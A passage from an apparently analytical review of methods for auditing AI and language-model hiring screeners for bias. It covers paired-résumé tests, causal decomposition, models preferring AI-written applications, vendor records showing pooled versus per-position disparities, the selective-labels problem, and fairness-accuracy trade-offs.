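In equal pairs, the differences between groups depended on the cue for race and sex. When only names suggested them, the models over-assessed every group 10% to 12% of the time. When awards or memberships stated them, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other three groups. Part of that difference might come from how the models weigh particular awards, even though the researchers meant the awards to be irrelevant to the job.

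Some individual models had much larger gaps. For nurse practitioners, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37% of equal pairs and the White candidate in 14%, and abstained in the rest. GPT-5 chose each candidate in 8%. When the researchers did not allow abstentions, the models as a whole chose White men least often, although GPT-5 again had almost no gap.

### How the answer format affects the test

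A qualification can affect a model's score without affecting its decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They tested four open-weight models in six answer formats and repeated each request 20 times. The table gives the share of jobs in which the model judged the résumé less favorably after they removed required qualifications. For yes-or-no answers, this means the model shortlisted the résumé less often across the 20 repeats.

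| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | Score from 0 to 100, one removed | Score from 0 to 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

For a software engineering job, MiniMax lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 when the candidate lost three required qualifications, but still shortlisted the candidate every time. A screener this lenient would also show little or no gap in shortlisting rates between groups, because almost everyone would be shortlisted.

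Converting scores to yes-or-no decisions requires a cutoff, and the same score can correspond to a yes from one model and a no from another. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's own decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax to 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS.

In side-by-side comparisons, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. Studies by Rozado and by Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage for the first position instead, so an auditor correcting for order can't assume which position a model favors.

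Roy and colleagues also compared names, and found no significant difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. When the names suggested different ethnic groups and sexes in the United States, only Nemotron's scores differed significantly. For example, its median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

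### Whether a qualification counts equally for everyone

Two groups can have the same average score even if a screener weighs their qualifications differently. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), tests for this with a factorial design, which includes every combination of attribute values. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, created 10,800 profiles of software developers in France and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each of the 172,800 pairs out of 10 for the chance of being hired.

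Because the attributes varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one. Having one year of experience when the project required five lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points. Having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, and having quite different technical skills lowered it by 0.7. A woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the average score by 0.002 points or less.

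The weights differed slightly between groups. When both matched the project perfectly, a man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than a man with a European name. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for the man with the Arabic name, which more than offset that gap, but his penalty for having no track record was 0.068 points larger. These effects largely cancel out in the average.

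Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as applying fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong for effects this small. If four missing years of experience lowered a score by 2.25 points and each day counted equally, a penalty of 0.026 points would equal about 17 days of experience. The result comes from a single older model, but the method is valuable because, in another screener, it could reveal a much larger difference that an average would miss.

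### Dividing a gap into paths

In a real applicant pool, qualifications are not independent of race and sex. A causal decomposition tries to work out how much of a gap comes through qualifications and how much comes through other paths. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the effect of a protected trait on a résumé's score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

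The total effect of sex is the change in score when an applicant's sex is changed and education, experience, name and address change to whatever they would then have been. The direct effect is the change in score when sex is changed but these four stay the same. The effect through qualifications comes from the changes in education and experience, and the effect through proxies comes from the changes in name and address. Each of these last two effects can depend on whether the other set of changes has already been made, so Yu and colleagues calculate them in both orders and take the average.

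This requires résumés with a realistic relationship between group and qualifications. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 of them for five occupations, using American survey data on education, location and work history, and names from official records. They then tested combinations of occupation, résumé format, protected trait and model, 120 cases in all, and found several patterns:

| Pattern | Cases |
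|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé does not reveal the trait explicitly | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect only through qualifications | 6 of 120 |
| An effect only through proxies | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The best argument for the method is that it can detect bias that a difference in qualifications cancels out in the average scores. If a model directly favours men by two points but women have qualifications worth two points more, the average scores are equal. An auditor who compared only these averages would miss that a woman scores lower than a man with the same qualifications.

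The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. A model that reads only text can learn an applicant's sex only from that text, so an analysis that took full account of every name and qualification should find no direct effect. Yu and colleagues combined detailed categories into broader ones to make their estimates stable, so some of the "direct" effect may come from differences between names in the same category. They have not yet tested the method on a model with a planted bias of known size, which would help to settle this.

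Choosing these labels also means taking a position on the legal question. Yu and colleagues count education as a job-relevant path, but the diploma requirement that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs* also screened applicants by education. An address is usually a proxy, but it could matter for a job that requires living nearby. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which paths are fair is a normative choice and that others could sort the attributes differently. An auditor could run the decomposition under each plausible sorting and report how much the result changes.

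### Applications written by AI

A screener can also favour an applicant for using a particular writing tool. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread and had several models produce their own versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. After controlling for content quality, the researchers measured this bias at 67% to 82% for the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

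Even when all applicants use AI, their scores can depend on which model they use. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. Letters from the two small models that run on an applicant's own computer generally scored worst.

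To see whether this could change who gets through, Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into a stronger and a weaker half by the screener's scores for their CVs, then gave the two halves letters written by different models. When all the letters came from the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half. In the worst pairing, using different models pushed out about 1.8 more, roughly doubling the number displaced.

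The preference became much weaker when the screener was also given the CV. The largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the preference seems to come from ordinary features of the text, especially how closely a letter matches the wording of the job advertisement and how readable it is. An employer might reasonably value a well-targeted letter, but here the difference came from the software the applicant used. Nobody checked the ranking of the CVs against human judgments, so a "stronger" CV is one that the screener rated higher.

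Choice of software is not a protected trait, but it could still produce a disparate impact if some groups use the favoured tools less. Pagan and colleagues expect people with less money to be at a disadvantage. An auditor can measure the effect with the qualification-conditional gap by treating users of different tools as the groups. In an audit of race or sex, each group's applications should come equally often from each writing model, or the auditor could confuse a preference for a tool with a preference for a group. Partly for this reason, Castleman and colleagues used two models to write their résumés. They did not find that Claude and Gemini consistently did better on résumés they had written themselves.

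Employers can reduce models' preference for AI-written résumés over human-written ones. Xu and colleagues either told models to ignore where a résumé came from or combined their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the preference by 17% to 63%.

### How much a known ranking can cover

The main objection to building résumés in a known order is that few real candidates differ so neatly. Suppose a job has n relevant qualifications and each candidate has each one with probability ½, independently of the others. The chance that one candidate has everything the other has is

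2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

This covers 34% of pairs with six qualifications, 11% with ten, and only 0.6% with 20. Real qualifications tend to go together, which would raise these figures, but differences in degree, such as years of experience, would lower them. In most of the remaining pairs, each candidate has something the other lacks, like the licensed nurse and the more experienced one.

Castleman and colleagues reply that their test is a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. A screener that can't recognise a candidate with one extra qualification is unlikely to be reliable when the choice is harder. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to reject a screener, but passing it is much weaker support for using one. They also argue that valid comparisons between pairs guarantee a coherent ranking of a whole pool. That doesn't follow from their two axioms, which put no limits on how a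 screener treats candidates with different strengths. A screener could satisfy both axioms and still prefer the licence to the experience, the experience to a management course, and the course to the licence.

Even when one résumé is an edited version of the other, people may dispute which is better. Roy and colleagues asked people who work in the relevant fields to compare base résumés with edited versions, with the edits highlighted. In 20.4% of 186 judgments, the reviewers either saw no difference or preferred the version meant to be weaker. An auditor could drop the disputed pairs, or report results separately for pairs on which the reviewers agree.

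An auditor who doesn't know which candidate is better can still test the harder comparisons for discrimination by swapping the names between the two applications, as Rozado did. The auditor needs the ranking to tell whether the screener chose well and to express its bias as an amount of qualification.

An employer can also state how much one qualification is worth relative to another, for example that the licence is worth three years of experience. An auditor could then use the factorial method to check whether the model weighs them similarly and does so equally for men and women. This makes many more candidates comparable, but only by that employer's judgment.

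Credentials may reflect earlier discrimination. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 applicants, all equally able, but because of past discrimination, 40 from A and only 20 from B got a good internship. A screener that interviews exactly those with the internship selects 80% of A and 40% of B. An audit that counts the internship as a qualification will miss this difference, because it compares only applicants with the same credential and so finds a qualification-conditional gap of zero.

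One reply is that an employer should answer for its own decisions, not for how internships were awarded. This is somewhat persuasive if the internship taught skills people need for the job. It is much less persuasive if the internship only signals an ability that the others also have, because the employer is then turning away people who could do the work just as well. Disregarding every credential with unequal access is not a good solution, since the employer would also disregard many real skills.

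The best an auditor can do with test résumés is to fix the list of relevant qualifications before the test and report the gap with and without the disputed ones. In the internship example, one calculation would show no gap and the other a gap of 40 points. Choosing between them would depend on whether people with the internship do the job better, which the test can't measure because its invented candidates never start work.

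## Records of real hiring and promotion decisions

An employer's records describe real applicants and, for those it hired, how well they did the job. But applicants from different groups may not be equally qualified, so a gap between groups in the screener's decisions could come from the screener or from differences in qualifications.

### One vendor and 156 employers

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that sold screening software. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

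The software assessed applicants by how they played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 people already in the job from that of random people in its database. The model did not recommend 42% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at those. Because the software was not a language model, the results show little about how one would rate a résumé, but they are evidence of what can happen when one vendor screens real people for many employers.

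Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants relative to White applicants, is 0.90, which looks acceptable because it is well above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had earlier published pooled figures that also raised no concern. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately.

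| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the best-treated group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

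These counts include positions where the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant after a correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without the correction, the counts would be 136 and 75.

The extra recommendations amount to 29 per 100 applications from Black applicants to the flagged positions and 25 per 100 from Asian applicants. These gaps are far larger than the few percentage points found in most name-swap experiments, but they measure something different, because nobody knows whether the applicants were equally qualified. The software received no names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

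These counts could be too low or too high. Fewer than half of the applicants reported their race, and a position needed at least 30 who did, so the analysis probably missed some gaps. It may also overstate gaps, because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high, especially when there are more groups. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on them, but part of the increase over 26% may come from comparing more groups.

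### Why the unit of analysis decides the verdict

In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, the researchers imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
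| Black applicants recommended | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants recommended | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Impact ratio of the group that does worse | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

An auditor who pools the two jobs finds perfect equality, even though one job has a large gap against White applicants and the other has a larger gap against Black applicants. Recommendations for the warehouse job don't help someone rejected for the finance job, and the US guidelines on employee selection treat each job separately.

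Large gaps in the opposite direction were rare at pymetrics, where only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Averaging in positions with no gap is enough to explain the result. A gap of 29 points in about a quarter of applications, and no gap in the rest, averages to 7.5 points. If the other group's rate is 58.3%, the impact ratio is 0.87, which passes. So a vendor can pass a pooled audit even when a quarter of Black applicants' applications go to positions that fail.

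Splitting the data too finely leaves too few applicants in each position to rule out chance. An auditor can combine small positions if they use the same model, the same cutoff and similar job requirements, and then average the gaps within each position instead of pooling all the applicants. A language model reads the job description as well as its instructions, so it can screen applicants differently for two postings even when the instructions are identical.

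Stanford HAI also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but the 26% is a share of applications, not applicants. It adds that these tools "increase racial bias", which the study can't establish because there is no record of how recruiters would have judged the same people.

### Rejection everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, they may all reject the same people. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each decision were independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, these figures would be about 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰).

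That benchmark is rough because rejection rates vary widely between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. The result for four applications comes from 35,712 people, but the result for ten comes from only 522, of whom about 21 got no recommendation.

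The likely mechanism is that the company kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so a poor session also hurt the applicant's chances with the next employer. Some employers shared a model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess of such rejections may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

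This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that any two recruiters might notice. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 60% chance. If we applied the average of 40% to everyone, we would expect all four employers to reject 2.6% of applicants. The correct figure is (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) ÷ 2, or 6.6%, even though the employers share no software and decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicant quality and that this affects the finding. A better test would send the same real applicants to employers with different vendors.

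To check whether these people were unsuitable for every job, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. This worked for 939 people, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models. But people don't apply for jobs at random across the whole economy. When the simulation limited applicants to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

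An auditor could run the same simulation on a language model by giving it one set of applications with many employers' job descriptions and instructions. This would be worth doing before a single model screens applicants for most of an industry, because the people it rejects everywhere may not belong to any protected group, so an ordinary audit may never detect them.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

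To calculate a qualification-conditional gap, the auditor has to know who was qualified. The pymetrics records contain no measure of qualification, and an employer's own records usually contain one only for the people it hired.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply. The employer hires 50 from group A, of whom 45 do well, and 25 from group B, of whom 24 do well. Whether it treated qualified people equally depends on how many qualified people it turned away:

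| | Qualified A applicants hired | Qualified B applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| If 60 in each group were qualified | 45 of 60 (75%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| If 60 in A and 30 in B were qualified | 45 of 60 (75%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

The employer strongly favours A in the first case and slightly favours B in the second, but its records are identical in both. Comparing the people who got the job doesn't distinguish the cases either, because B's hires did better than A's (96% against 90%) in both. That result suggests that B applicants faced a higher bar, although in the second case the employer favours B.

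Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It affects building screeners as well as auditing them, because a model trained on past hires learns nothing directly about the people the employer rejected.

### A method from the bail courts

Judges who set bail have the same problem, since they learn whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime only if they release the defendant. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

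Their measure of discrimination is a qualification-conditional gap, the difference in recommended release between White and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They average the gap among defendants who would misbehave and the gap among those who would not, weighting each by that group's share of all defendants. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that this kind of measure includes both prejudice and statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker judges people partly by their group's average.

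The method relies on New York assigning judges to cases roughly at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and on some judges releasing many more of them than others. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released, then extended the line to where a judge would release everyone. The line's height at that point estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group, including the people judges detained. They used the same method to estimate the share of defendants who would misbehave *and* whom an algorithm would recommend for release.

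They applied this to 595,186 cases, 268 judges and their own algorithm, which used details of the offence and the defendant's criminal history but not race.

| Estimate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would misbehave if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would misbehave, and the algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would misbehave | 65% | 49% |

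The last row is the second row divided by the first. Overall, the algorithm recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for White defendants, and 7.9 of those points remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler algorithm gave a similar result.

Most of the gap was among people who would misbehave, and the gap among those who would behave was not statistically significant. An audit of equal opportunity would not detect a gap like this in hiring, because that standard applies only to qualified people.

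Arnold and colleagues suggest that the method could work for employers who meet two requirements. Chance has to determine which decision-maker handles a case, as when a company passes applications to its recruiters in rotation. The company also has to measure the qualifications of the people it selects. If that measure is a supervisor's opinion, any bias in the opinion will also affect the result.

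Extending the line is a bigger problem in hiring. Judges in New York released 73% of defendants on average, so the line had to be extended only a short way. If a recruiter hires 5% of applicants, nearly all of the line is guesswork. Ignoring the missing outcomes in the bail data would have lowered the estimated gap by only 1.2 points, but there is little reason to expect such a small error when most outcomes are missing. The method is more promising for an early stage of hiring, where the decision is whether to interview an applicant and the outcome is the result of a work test.

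Replacing all the recruiters with one language model removes the variation the method needs, because one screener with one cutoff gives only one data point, which is not enough to fit a line. An employer can still audit a new model by running it on old applications that several recruiters handled, as Arnold and colleagues did when they tested their algorithm on cases that judges had already decided.

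A more direct approach is to give a work test to randomly chosen applicants, whatever the screener thinks of them. These applicants represent the whole pool, so no extrapolation is needed, but the method takes many tests. Suppose half the applicants are qualified and the screener selects about half of those. Testing 300 people from each group would then measure the gap in selection rates among qualified people to within about 11 percentage points either way, and a margin of 5 points would take roughly 1,500 from each. A large employer could afford that many tests for a common job, but a small one couldn't.

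A follow-up, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), traces the discrimination to inputs that differ between groups even among people with the same potential outcomes. Measuring and removing those differences eliminated the gap in the bail data. The new algorithms also predicted misconduct better, because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

### Promotion and ratings of "potential"

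For promotions, the employer has a record of how every candidate performed in their current job. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain from 2011 to 2015. Every year, managers rated each employee from 1 to 3 on past performance and on potential, meaning what the employee might contribute in future. Many large firms use this system, known as the Nine Box.

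Women got better performance ratings than men and were 7.4% more likely to get the top one, but they were 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. About 11.0% of women were promoted each year, compared with 12.6% of men. A rise from 2 to 3 in the potential rating was associated with an increase of 9.0 percentage points in the yearly chance of promotion, compared with 3.2 points for the same rise in the performance rating. Differences in potential ratings account for about half of the promotion gap, or a third after controlling for performance, demographics and location.

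Benson and colleagues checked whether the managers were right about potential by looking at what happened next. Among men and women with the same two ratings, the women got higher performance ratings the following year, and women were also less likely to leave. Yet their potential ratings stayed low. Performance ratings are also partly subjective, but women did better too in a group of sales workers whose sales the firm recorded.

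The managers' reasons for this are less certain. Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, name stereotyping and strategic retention as possible explanations. Strategic retention would mean that managers gave men higher ratings to keep them, since men were more likely to leave if the firm passed them over.

Promotion records also have the missing-outcome problem, because nobody sees how the unpromoted would have done in the higher job. Benson and colleagues addressed this by using changes in the number of openings. When more positions open up, the firm promotes people who would otherwise have just missed out, and among these people the women did better than the men.

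The pattern isn't universal. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, studied 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesaler. Men got higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible. An employer would have to check its own ratings before assuming they resemble the retailer's.

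If they do, a language model that uses them can pass most audits and still disadvantage women. Women's lower potential ratings account for 0.90 points of the retailer's 1.64-point gap, while their better performance ratings narrow it by 0.16. A model that was not given anyone's sex, but weighted the ratings as the firm did, would therefore still promote women about 0.7 points less often each year. A name-swap experiment would not detect this difference, and neither would a comparison of men and women with the same ratings if the auditor counted potential as a qualification.

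The auditor has to check whether a rating means the same thing for men and women by comparing the later performance of those who got the same rating. At the retailer, women rated 2 for potential tended to perform better later than men rated 2. An employer could make this comparison from its own records alone, before giving the ratings to any screener.

Deleting the potential ratings is a crude solution, because they help to predict future performance. Benson and colleagues estimate that ignoring them would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the later performance of the people promoted. They estimate that raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve expected performance, but warn that managers might respond by marking women down further. This adjustment also raises a legal question, because it treats people differently by sex.

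Ferreira, Nikolowa and Pikulina (2026), in *Biased Promotions*, note that it is unclear whether audit studies can detect bias in internal promotions. A researcher cannot realistically send fictitious employees to a manager who knows the whole team. An auditor can still swap the names in the files that a language model reads, as Rozado did, but this tests only for bias that the model adds to the managers' judgments.

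### A vendor compares its product with language models

Eightfold, which sells hiring software, published one of the few comparisons that use real applicants and language models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), all Eightfold employees, tested nine language models and the company's own product, Match Score, on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They conclude that employers should be wary of off-the-shelf language models, which compete with Match Score.

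Match Score came out ahead on both accuracy and equal selection rates. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate at random, it scored the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. Its lowest impact ratio for race was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ran from 0.640 to 0.809. These are the selection rates for some of the groups:

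| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

The conflict of interest matters more because several design choices probably favor Match Score. A candidate counts as "successful" after getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job, so the test measures how well a model agrees with recruiters rather than how well it predicts job performance. Eightfold trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, whereas the language models got only instructions. The pairs also come from Eightfold's own audit data. The paper does not rule out that recruiters saw the Match Score when they decided whom to interview, in which case the score was partly predicting its own effect on their decisions.

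The fairness figures pool candidates for many different jobs, a problem that Bommasani and colleagues identified. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American with Asian candidates, while the ratio between Black and White candidates is 0.96. Asian candidates may have applied more often for jobs that suited their résumés, or the model may have favoured them, and pooled rates can't distinguish these explanations. Anzenberg and colleagues had removed the names, so the model was not reacting to names. The paper reports only overall selection rates, although they also had a record of who succeeded. Comparing selection rates among successful candidates from each group would have been closer to measuring equal opportunity.

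The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is still a useful template because it measures accuracy and group differences on the same real applications. An independent auditor could repeat it for each job, using a performance measure that no vendor's score had influenced.

Anzenberg and colleagues also argue that their result refutes the idea of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If one screener beats another on both measures, the worse one had room to improve on both, but Eightfold may still be unable to narrow the remaining gaps in Match Score without losing accuracy.

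## The trade-off between fairness and accuracy as a curve

An employer that knows how well a score predicts qualification in each group can work out what a smaller gap would cost. The pool of 200 applicants used earlier has 50 qualified people among the 100 in group A and 30 among the 100 in group B. The perfect screener picked out exactly those 80. A more realistic screener makes mistakes, and this one makes more of them in group B:

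| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants with a high score | 45 of 50 | 21 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants with a high score | 5 of 50 | 7 of 70 |
| High scorers who are qualified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Low scorers who are qualified | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 72 (12.5%) |

The employer has 78 interviews to give, one for each high scorer. If it interviews all the high scorers, it reaches 66 of the 80 qualified people. These include 90% of the qualified people in A but only 70% of those in B, a gap of 20 percentage points that violates equal opportunity.

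### What each step towards equality costs

To narrow the gap without adding interviews, the employer can take some from high scorers in A and give them to low scorers in B. It can't tell which high scorers are unqualified, so it has to choose among them at random. On average, each interview it moves loses 0.9 qualified people from A and gains 0.125 from B, a net loss of 0.775. The gap shrinks by

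0.9/50 + 0.125/30 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

| Interviews moved | Qualified A applicants interviewed | Qualified B applicants interviewed | Gap, in points | Qualified people interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 70.8% | 15.6 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 82.8% | 71.7% | 11.1 | 62.9 |
| 6 | 79.2% | 72.5% | 6.7 | 61.4 |
| 8 | 75.6% | 73.3% | 2.3 | 59.8 |
| 9 | 73.8% | 73.8% | about 0 | 59.0 |

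These points lie on the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of outcomes where improving either fairness or accuracy would worsen the other, given the information available. With these scores and 78 interviews, no other selection includes as many qualified people at the same gap.

The frontier is a straight line here because every moved interview causes the same loss, about 0.35 qualified interviewees per percentage point. Finer scores would bend it into a curve, because the employer would start by moving interviews from the weakest high scorers in A to the strongest low scorers in B. The loss would be small for the first moves and grow with later ones.

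The 20-point gap closes mostly because A falls by about 16 points, while B rises by about 4. The nine interviews move from applicants in A with a 90% chance of being qualified to low scorers in B with a 12.5% chance, so about eight fewer qualified people are interviewed in A and about one more in B. Someone who cares a lot about equal opportunity may still accept that, but it does very little for qualified people in B.

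### Better information moves the whole curve

B's qualified applicants do worse because the screener is worse at recognising them. Suppose the employer improves the screener, for example by adding a short work test, so that it gives high scores to 24 of B's 30 qualified applicants and only 4 of the 70 unqualified ones. The number of high scorers is still 28, so the employer needs no extra interviews.

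| B applicants with a high score | Gap if all 78 high scorers get an interview | Qualified people interviewed | Qualified people interviewed after equalising the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 qualified, 7 unqualified | 20 points | 66 | 59 |
| 24 qualified, 4 unqualified | 10 points | 69 | 65 |
| 27 qualified, 1 unqualified | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The modestly improved screener in the second row halves the gap and finds three more qualified people. If the employer then moves about five interviews to close the rest of the gap, it finds 65 qualified people, one fewer than the original screener found with a 20-point gap.

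More interviews would also help B without hurting A, but raising B's rate from 70% to 90% would take 48 extra interviews to find six more qualified people among the low scorers. A work test might well be cheaper, but it would have to improve predictions for B, since a test that improved them only for A could widen the gap.

### The shape of the frontier

Economists have worked out what determines the shape of such frontiers in general. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, start from each group's error, which is the average loss from the decisions about its members. In the simplest case, this is the share of the group for whom the decision is wrong, either because an unqualified person gets through or because a qualified person doesn't. If the errors are e_A and e_B, one outcome is better than another for anyone who cares about accuracy and fairness when

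- e_A is no higher,
- e_B is no higher, and
- the difference |e_A − e_B| is no larger,

with a strict improvement in at least one of the three. The frontier contains every achievable outcome that no other achievable outcome beats in this sense.

Its shape depends on two rules, the one that makes A's error as small as possible and the one that does the same for B. The inputs are skewed towards A if A has the lower error under its own best rule and does at least as well as B even under B's best rule. They are balanced if each group does better than the other under its own best rule. (Exact ties also count as balanced.)

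When the inputs are balanced, moving along the frontier always lowers one group's error and raises the other's. When they are skewed, the frontier also has a stretch along which both groups' errors rise while the difference between them shrinks. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in the published version that making decisions less accurate for both groups in the name of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means only that somebody with a strong enough preference for equality would choose it.

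The imperfect screener is skewed because the same rule, interviewing high scorers and rejecting low scorers, is best for both groups but has a lower error rate in A. The rate is 10% in A (5 qualified people missed and 5 unqualified people let through) and 16% in B (9 missed and 7 let through).

Liang and colleagues' main model has no fixed number of places, so the employer could equalise these errors by interviewing fewer people, though this wouldn't help anyone in B. If the employer knows each applicant's group, it can reject seven or eight of A's high scorers, which raises A's error to 16% and leaves B's unchanged. If it doesn't know the group, it has to reject about 23% of all high scorers at random, which raises the error to about 19% in both groups.

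Some people would choose a more equal outcome even if it left nobody better off. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants did so, though the same people might not accept such an outcome in hiring.

A designer can express such preferences as a score to maximise:

−γ_A e_A − γ_B e_B − γ_f |e_A − e_B|

The first two weights reflect how much each group's errors matter, and the third reflects how much the difference between them matters. Every point on the frontier is best for some choice of weights, so an employer can use the frontier to narrow its options but needs the weights to choose one. When the frontier is straight, as in the first example, a small disagreement about the weights can move the best point from one end to the other. An employer willing to give up at most 0.3 qualified interviewees to close the gap by one point should move no interviews,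 while one willing to give up 0.4 should move all nine.

Liang and colleagues estimated the frontier for two sets of medical records, but had no hiring data. In the first set, which covered 48,784 patients, the task was to predict who would have the most chronic illnesses. The rule that was best for Black patients was wrong for 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. The rule that was best for White patients was wrong for 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. Both rules were more accurate for White patients, so the inputs were skewed towards them, and most points on the frontier reduced the difference in error rates by making predictions worse for both groups.

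In the second dataset, which has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, there was almost no trade-off. The task was to predict which patients would return to hospital, and the error was about 39% for both men and women, whichever group the rule was designed for. An employer could also find almost no trade-off in its own data and still have a screener that is often wrong, as the rule was here.

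### When hiding the group hurts everyone

Regulators often can't choose an employer's screener, but they can restrict what goes into it. "Ban the box" rules, for example, stop employers from using applicants' criminal history. Liang and colleagues model this with a designer who controls the inputs and an employer who then chooses the most accurate rule. The designer can remove an input, round it off or add noise to it.

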